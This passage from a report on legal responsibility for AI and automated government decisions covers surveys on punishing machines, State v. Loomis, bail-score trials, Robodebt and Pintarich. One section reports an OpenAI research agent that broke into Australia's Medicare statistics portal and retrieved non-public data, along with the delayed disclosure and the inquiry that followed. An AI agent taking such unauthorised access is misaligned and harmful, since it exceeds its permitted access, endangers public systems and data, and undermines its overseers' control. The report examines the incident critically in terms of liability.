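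Language models produce reasons on request, which brings Hu's second condition much closer to being met than it was in 2019. Tasioulas's objection to justifications written afterwards also applies to those reasons. The test set by Gless, Silverman and Weigend is harder to pass and to apply. A model can write that it understands it did wrong, but it isn't clear what evidence would show that it actually understands.

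### What people think punishment would achieve

If Simmler and Markwalder are right, whether robots can be guilty depends partly on public attitudes, which can be measured. In their experiment, Lima and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each of them a randomly chosen story in which a human or a machine caused harm, either under human supervision or completely autonomously. Participants wanted to punish the machines, but less than they wanted to punish the humans. They also held the machines less responsible (1.48 against 2.34 on the four-point scale also used for punishment). They held autonomous agents slightly more responsible than supervised ones and wanted to punish them slightly more.

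The participants who had a machine in their story also answered questions about punishment on a five-point scale centred on zero.

| Question about the machine | Mean answer |
| --- | --- |
| Would punishment achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would punishment deter it from future offences? | −0.75 |
| Could it learn from its wrongful actions? | +0.55 |
| Should it be able to hold assets? | −0.96 |
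| Should it have some physical independence? | −0.55 |

People who expected punishment to deter the machine were more inclined to punish it (a correlation of 0.34), but believing that it could learn made no difference (−0.02). So people who wanted to punish the machine were probably not trying to correct it. A smaller replication with 244 people, chosen to resemble the US population, supported the findings.

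The comparison with humans is less reliable because the machine groups answered the questions in the table before they read the story, while the human group had no such questions. Thinking about whether punishing a machine makes sense may have reduced the machine groups' wish to punish it.

These answers give Simmler and Markwalder only half of what they need, because people react to a machine's wrongdoing a little as they would to a person's but don't believe that punishing it would achieve the aims of punishment. They also cast doubt on Hu's hope that a conviction would comfort victims, although nobody in the study was a victim. The answer on assets bears directly on paragraph 59(f), since an electronic person with no assets could not pay anyone, and participants objected to assets more than to anything else on the list.

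### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. A person who did the same might well have committed a crime. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which it used internally, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

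OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public, and staff found the message a day later. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach that month and said OpenAI would face legal consequences.

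OpenAI apologized on 29 September after its agents breached Australian government websites (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry. Sam Altman, who heads the company, had declined to appear. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". According to the same article, Kwon said the delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first.

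Kwon could explain why OpenAI had delayed, because people there had chosen to wait. He could describe the break-in only from the outside, as accidental and not very sophisticated. Making the agent a legal person would not have given the committee a better witness. It might have given OpenAI another party to blame for the break-in, but not for the four weeks of silence after its staff had documented it.

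No one had been prosecuted over the breach by November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Unauthorised access offences generally require that someone knew the access was unauthorised. If no employee meant the agent to break in, and the agent cannot have a guilty mind, there may be nobody to convict, which is about as close to Matthias's gap as a real case is likely to come.

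The government responded by focusing on the company's fault. It accepted 18 recommendations from an official review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law. The review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Gless, Silverman and Weigend set a similar threshold for holding operators liable for negligence.

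The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that AI companies will have to report such incidents, instead of choosing whether to, and that a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government was still considering the new offence and plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027.

### A gap closed or a shield for the makers

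The best case for AI personality today rests on incentives and has little to do with guilt. AI Frontiers describes an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent with goals of its own would need money and computing power to pursue them, and the threat of losing these could give it a reason to obey the law even if it felt nothing. This might work for some future agent, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody knows whether legal incentives would influence an AI system's behaviour, and it expresses doubt that today's language models should have personality.

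Joanna Bryson and colleagues argued in 2017 that electronic persons could be used as liability shields, as companies already are. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who had allegedly split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that the thin insurance and the divided fleet were not enough, on their own, to make him personally liable. A manufacturer that could set up a separate person for every robot, and decide how much money each one held, would find it even easier to avoid liability.

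The effect of making a robot liable therefore depends largely on whether its liability adds to the maker's or replaces it. If it adds to the maker's, victims lose nothing, but they gain little that compulsory insurance and a fund could not give them. Parliament listed both of those measures, and neither requires paragraph 59(f). If the robot's liability replaces the maker's, the maker has less reason to prevent harm.

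A public agency could also use a robot's legal personality as a shield. If Nevada's drafting tool were a legal person with its own fund, a claimant who lost her benefit because of a bad draft might be paid quickly. The department could then consider the matter closed, even though she still would not know why the referee had signed the draft.

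## Risk scores at sentencing in State v. Loomis

Electronic personhood remained a proposal, but by 2017 American judges had been using risk scores for some time. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and the judge receives it as one item in a file. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score at sentencing when neither the judge nor the defendant can find out how the software produced it.

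### From a guilty plea to prison

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three but had them "read in", a Wisconsin procedure that lets the judge consider them when choosing a sentence.

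The judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. Wisconsin's corrections department had chosen it in 2012 for its own staff. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The background report warned against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked Horne to consider the scores anyway.

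Horne ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's record, including his record under supervision, and the risk assessment tools together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend." He imposed two sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that Judge Horne did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Horne replied that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores.

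### How COMPAS produces a score and what the company kept secret

Staff fill in a COMPAS assessment from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. The program compares the answers with data on other offenders and gives a score from one to ten on each scale. Loomis's report listed 21 questions with his answers. It recorded 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. It did not show how much each answer counted toward the scores, because Northpointe treats these weights as a trade secret.

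If the true number of arrests was ten, Loomis could have pointed out the mistake, but neither he nor Horne could have worked out whether correcting it would lower the score by three points or not at all.

The formula behind COMPAS is probably simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that Equivant still publishes little about how COMPAS works. Researchers who have tried to reconstruct it think it is close to a weighted sum, in which each answer adds or subtracts a fixed amount. A person can understand a formula like that, so COMPAS is a poor example of Matthias's responsibility gap. That gap concerns learning machines that even their makers cannot predict, whereas Loomis could not inspect COMPAS because its maker chose to keep the formula private and the state chose to buy the program on those terms.

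The formula is not especially accurate either. Researchers often measure accuracy by how often a person who reoffended has a higher score than a person who did not. A coin toss would get this right 50 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review that found rates between 64 and 73 percent for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote separately in Loomis's case, cited a study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

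### A score the judge may consider but not rely on

Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy, they described a group instead of him, and they took his gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016, without a dissent.

To support his argument about accuracy, Loomis relied on earlier cases in which courts had sentenced people on information that the defence never saw. The court replied that he and Judge Horne had the same copy of the assessment, and that he could check his answers and argue that the scores were wrong. This is true, but having the same copy as the judge would not have helped Loomis show that the formula was wrong, because the judge knew as little about it as he did.

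The court largely accepted that risk scores describe groups rather than individuals. A young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed under supervision will get a medium or high violence risk score even if he has never been violent. The corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

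Because COMPAS's method was secret, nobody in the courtroom could determine how it used gender. Loomis thought that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state maintained that it only compared men with men and women with women. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender.

The court then limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack summarised the rule in her own opinion as allowing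 judges to consider COMPAS but not to rely on it.

These limits are hard to apply to Loomis's case. Deciding that someone is too dangerous for probation usually means sending him to prison, and Horne had named the tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. The court concluded that he had "essentially" given the score "little or no weight", relying mainly on what he said later, when the sentence he had imposed was being challenged. Horne may well have been right, but only the judge knows whether he considered a score or relied on it, and he can satisfy the rule in either case by listing enough other reasons.

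Advisory use also requires the decision-maker to know enough to disagree. Horne could explain why 12 arrests worried him but not why they amounted to a high score. The justices knew little more than he did. Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused without giving a reason. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

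### Whether the written cautions work

The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings to keep the scores in their place. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must now list the limits on its use and tell the judge that:

- the company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
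- some studies ask whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- the corrections department was its intended user, not sentencing judges.

The court allowed for updates, for example if Wisconsin completed a validation study.

These are fair warnings, but a judge cannot do much with them. The one about minority offenders refers to an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants in Florida as high risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A tool might be used on two groups of 100 people, one in which 50 people will reoffend and one in which 20 will. It could be equally good for both groups by two measures: it catches 60 percent of the reoffenders,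 and 60 percent of the people it rates as high risk do reoffend. In the first group it would rate 50 people as high risk, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who would not reoffend. In the second it would rate 20 people as high risk, 8 of them wrongly, or 10 percent. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, no tool can meet every standard of fairness at once when groups reoffend at different rates, except in highly unusual circumstances. Horne cannot tell from a warning that the scores may be unfair which kind of unfairness to correct, or by how much.

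*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who judged defendants from 50 real cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend and how confident they felt, but not whether they would grant bail. The warnings also didn't make participants better at identifying who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language, or adding that machine predictions are not very accurate, made essentially no difference.

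Judges might respond differently, since they have more practice at discounting evidence. The type of decision may matter too. Bail in the experiment was a yes-or-no question, so a slightly lower estimate of risk would seldom change the answer, but at sentencing it could shorten the term by a few months. Still, the experiment does not support the court's hope that written cautions will keep judges from giving the scores too much weight.

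### The Dane County trial

Nobody can check Horne's statement that the score made no difference to Loomis's sentence. Across many cases, however, researchers can test whether scores make a difference by showing them to the judge in only some of the cases. They did this for bail decisions, rather than sentences, in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019, using a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

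In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered the cases as they came in and gave the judge a printout of the PSA if the number was even. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family. The PSA uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

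Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial.

| Judge's decision and formula's recommendation | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, formula cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
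| Judge cash bail, formula signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 75.5 percent when the judge did. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed the PSA, but it is the rate of agreement without seeing the recommendation.) Seeing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by a net of about one case in 18. It barely changed how often the judge required cash bail, which was about a quarter of the time in both groups.

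It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody sees the mistake when a judge demands cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The random split solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many would behave well on a signature bond, but the number should be about the same in both groups. If 600 defendants get signature bonds and behave well in the group without the score, and 620 do in the group with it, then about 20 fewer people faced a needless demand for cash because of the score, whatever the unknown number is.

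Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's mistakes with and without the score. This held for both needless cash bail and releases that ended badly, and across race and gender.

They also compared the judge alone with the formula alone. No defendant in the trial had a bail decision from the formula alone, so they could only calculate a range for its error rate. Even so, the formula would clearly have made more needless demands for cash than the judge did, especially of non-white defendants. How much this matters depends on how bad a needless demand is compared with a mistaken release, where the defendant goes on to miss court or commit a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge alone was better if a needless demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a mistaken release. For new violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. The formula was never clearly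 better, even when a mistaken release counted 100 times as much as a needless demand.

The team also gave the PSA's information to Llama 3, a large language model, and asked it to decide. Llama 3's decisions were harsher than the judge's too, but it wasn't given the police officer's account, and the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call these results an illustration of their method, not the trial's final findings. The design may also have hidden part of the PSA's effect, because a judge who sees the PSA in half of cases could learn to anticipate it in the rest. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) combines the trial's data with simulated judges to study how differences in judges' responses can distort such estimates. A second randomised trial, in Utah, recorded everything the judge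 could see, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial's data to evaluate the PSA and look for ways to improve it.

### When judges overrule the score

The PSA is a simple tool, and a more advanced one might predict risk better than a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. If those figures are even roughly right, accuracy won't always be a reason to prefer the judge. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for assessing the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

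In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2024 that judges often departed from its advice. Some departures were lighter sentences associated with the offender's age, job or marriage. Judges also gave black offenders longer sentences than the tool's advice suggested. The tool's influence declined over time, which suggests that judges were not gradually giving up their own judgment.

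Frequent disagreement with the algorithm is therefore good evidence that a judge is actually reviewing its recommendations, but not that the review improves decisions. A study of 62 bail judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which predict very little.

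Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who show little sign of over-relying on them. This is only limited reassurance about Nevada's referees, because most of the good studies cover a few American tools and a judge can ignore a number more easily than a finished draft. The finding also weakens the case for buying the tools, since a score that judges mostly ignore is safely advisory but of little use.

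### Who people think is responsible for bail advice

Even if a risk score changes few decisions, it could affect whom people blame for them. In bail surveys, Lima and colleagues turned COMPAS scores of one to five into advice to grant bail and higher scores into advice to refuse it. Each participant read eight cases, four with a human adviser or decision-maker and four with an AI program in that role, and rated their agreement with statements about the human's or program's responsibility.

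Of the eight kinds of responsibility in the survey, participants agreed most strongly that the adviser should justify its advice. They expected this slightly less of an AI adviser than of a human one (a difference of 0.167 on a seven-point scale), and among those who made the decision the difference was not significant. Blame and the duty to pay compensation got the least support. COMPAS does badly by this standard because its maker withholds the justification for its scores.

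Participants also assigned more blame when a defendant got bail than when he did not. If the public reacts the same way, a judge or software company that fears criticism has a reason to lean towards detention. The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general, so the wider population may react differently.

In every case with an adviser, the judge had followed the advice, but the survey had no questions about the judge. Under Elish's idea of the crumple zone, the judge would take the blame for a bad score. But the judge might instead avoid blame by pointing to the low score of someone whose release went wrong.

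## Automated welfare debts in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an automated system for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. A judge who receives a risk score still has to choose a sentence, but under Robodebt the government often demanded money from people whose cases no official had looked at. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) put the debts unlawfully claimed between July 2015 and November 2019 at A$1.763 billion or more, from about 433,000 people.

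Much of what is known about the scheme comes from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, which reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

### How averaging created a debt

These benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the Tax Office, sometimes only as a total for the financial year. The Robodebt program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer reported, then compared the result with what the person had declared.

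Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Her job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing and receives a benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

Under a simplified rule, the benefit might be A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only A$50, so the program calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing. The program also understates her pay in the fortnights when she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefit then. If her employer had reported the dates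 of the job, the program would have divided her A$26,000 pay by the 13 fortnights she worked and calculated no debt.

Averaging gives the correct fortnightly income for someone whose pay never changes. But the law bases entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Before Robodebt, the department had used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income. Murphy declared debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount.

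Robodebt's program used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. Anyone could check the arithmetic, so the program hardly counts as a robot in this report's sense, and Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise. The scheme is still relevant to whether machines should take part in public decisions, because a program's output can settle a matter even if the program is not intelligent. A simple formula also does not guarantee an explanation. Recipients could not work out how the department had calculated their debts, because the notices did not explain it.

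### Taking officers out of the process

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years. Its officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, require the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after these checks.

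The new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years, and its expected savings depended on using as few staff as possible. Recipients had to go online and explain the difference between the two sets of records. If they did not respond, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the program averaged the income. The woman in the example would have received a letter naming her employer and giving her annual income as A$26,000. Both details are correct, so she might well have confirmed them, and nobody warned recipients that confirming the figures could put them in debt.

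Joel Townsend, who directs Monash University's law clinics, said in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* that the system had effectively shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed onto recipients. They might need payslips from five years earlier, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to respond online. It sent letters for former recipients to old addresses or to online accounts they might no longer check.

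In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so it could expect to average the income of most of the rest. By 27 January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averaging.

The removal of human review does not explain all of this. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff relied on the tax data to claim a debt when someone did not respond. People who apply an unlawful rule also produce unlawful debts. The department later hired large numbers of temporary staff because the online system worked so badly, but they mainly handled enquiries. Officers can prevent false debts only if they have the time and authority to ask for payslips, and the scheme's savings depended on officers not asking for them.

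Automation contributed more to the scale of the harm. After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. At the old rate, its officers would have taken a year to review 20,000 files.

### Warnings and appeals

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, Human Services passed on advice to the two responsible ministers, Marise Payne and Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison, who later became prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the legislation. By early March, the proposal going to Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that officials would continue to assess income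 in the same way.

By January 2017 the news media were widely reporting demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but it continued for almost three more years. Figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response* show about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so about four out of five came after the problems were public.

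Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, if they understood enough about their debt to do so. Several tribunal members cancelled debts, ruling that averaging alone could not prove them. Human Services disagreed but did not appeal. It corrected the debt in each case and kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

These appeals are a good test of a right to a fresh decision by a person. The recipients who won had received one, but that did not help the hundreds of thousands who never appealed, or make the department change the rule. A right to a human decision on appeal probably needs to come with a duty to act on what the appeals reveal.

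Other checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked about the scheme's legality in 2017 but left the question out of his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never had the opinion finalised and did not act on it.

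Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the government settled and accepted a declaration that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. Its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had already given it the same advice. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became final, the responsible minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely on that basis.

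### Refunds and settlements

The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. In 2020 it agreed to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging and to cancel those still unpaid. The Royal Commission puts the totals slightly lower than the courts do, at A$746 million in refunds and A$1.751 billion in debts written off.

A refund returns the money but does not compensate people for the time they went without it. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Compensation came through a class action, which the government first settled for A$112 million with Murphy's approval in June 2021. Not all of the roughly 648,000 class members received money, according to Clayton Utz's *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation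 not an essential ingredient*.

The Royal Commission later uncovered evidence that led the parties to reopen the case. In June 2026, Federal Court judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set aside the first settlement and approved another A$475 million, including A$35 million for the company that had funded the lawsuit. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because a class member had died. Beach wrote that many documented deaths were connected to Robodebts.

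The question of liability has largely been resolved, though this took more than six years from the start of the class action. The settlements are paid with public money, so the people who designed the scheme contribute to them only as taxpayers.

### What happened to the officials and ministers

In 2021 Murphy saw enough evidence that ministers and senior officials should have realised averaging was unreliable, but little that they had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission, which had heard 115 witnesses, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter.

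The Australian Public Service Commission investigated whether current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct. In June 2024, The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reported that the commission had found breaches by seven people and was still investigating seven more. The final count that September was twelve, including two former heads of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Agencies could fine, reprimand or demote the people who still worked for them, but could do little to penalise those who had left. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law so that former officials could also face a formal disciplinary finding.

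The new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) had received six referrals, concerning five officials and Morrison. It initially declined to investigate because it did not expect to find significant new evidence. In October 2024 the NACC's inspector criticised its head, Paul Brereton, for staying involved in that decision despite a professional connection with one of the six. The NACC began an investigation in April 2025 and published its report in March 2026.

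According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a former general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they prepared the Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four.

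The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts could not use key admissions made during the investigation. People questioned by the NACC have to answer even if the answers incriminate them, and in return the law limits how prosecutors can use those answers. This is a trade-off between accountability and punishment. De Somerville was disappointed with the result, but without these rules the public might know less about what the two officials did.

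Morrison remains the most disputed case. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC attributed his failure to recognise misleading advice to the departments' shortcomings. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed this as clearing his name. Three months later Beach described the scheme as "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility and competent oversight". Beach let the class action add a claim of misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The parties settled that claim, so it never went to trial.

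Many people could therefore be culpable for Robodebt, and the investigators did not use the staff who answered the telephones as a moral crumple zone. But the two findings of corruption were for officials lying to other officials, not for claiming money from people who did not owe it. The scheme made such claims hundreds of thousands of times, and in many cases no individual had made a choice about the person concerned.

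### When a letter is not a decision

In May 2018, while Robodebt was still running, the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an outcome that nobody chose is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, the three judges, Kerr, Moshinsky and Derrington (2018), disagreed about a letter from the Tax Office.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the Tax Office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, typed some details into a computer template and did not read the letter it produced before it went out. In the letter, the Tax Office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The Tax Office then maintained that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest, and in 2016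 it waived only a small part.

Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but they ruled against him because a decision to waive interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive it, so the letter expressed a decision that nobody had made. They accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

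Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation of a human mental process before every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority and was doing his job. Kerr argued that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's mistake, the Tax Office would have been bound by it. Otherwise, an agency could disown any letter by showing that its officer had been thinking something else.

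Sladen Legal's *Pintarich* (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 because the case had too little prospect of success. The majority's test therefore still stands.

Requiring a mind protected the agency that sent the letter and left Pintarich, who had borrowed money in reliance on it, unprotected. The ruling therefore gives less support than it first seems to for the argument that only something with a mind should decide. Kerr's doubt that such cases would be rare looks better founded now than it did in 2018, because a language model can draft whole letters for an official to send. In a later American case, by contrast, a court treated a chatbot's output as the officials' own.

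Parliament can avoid the problem by legislating that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Kerr cited a business names law that does this, and social security law has a similar provision. Robodebt notices could therefore be decisions in law, which people could challenge, even if no person had considered them.

### Reform since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which directly concern automated decisions. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain on their websites how they use automation, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated systems.

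The government has moved faster to stop officials misleading each other than to create a general law on automated decisions. By March 2026 it had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman, and the NACC considered these sufficient to prevent a repeat of the conduct it had found. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a general law in late 2024, but the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). A narrower change to the Privacy Act is due to take effect in December 2026. It will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people.

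Opening the algorithm to outside experts would probably have exposed Robodebt early, since they could have seen at once the error in averaging half a year's wages over all 26 fortnights of the year. Outside experts would learn less from inspecting a neural network, so the audit body would have more to do.

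## Diella, Albania's virtual minister for public procurement

Unlike the Australian officials who understated how far Robodebt relied on automation, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, overstated the role of an AI system called Diella. In September 2025, he presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for state contracts, and would make the process incorruptible. More than a year later, there was no evidence that Diella had awarded any contracts.

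The promise addressed corruption in public contracts, one of the main obstacles to Albania's goal of joining the European Union by 2030.

### The promise and the decree

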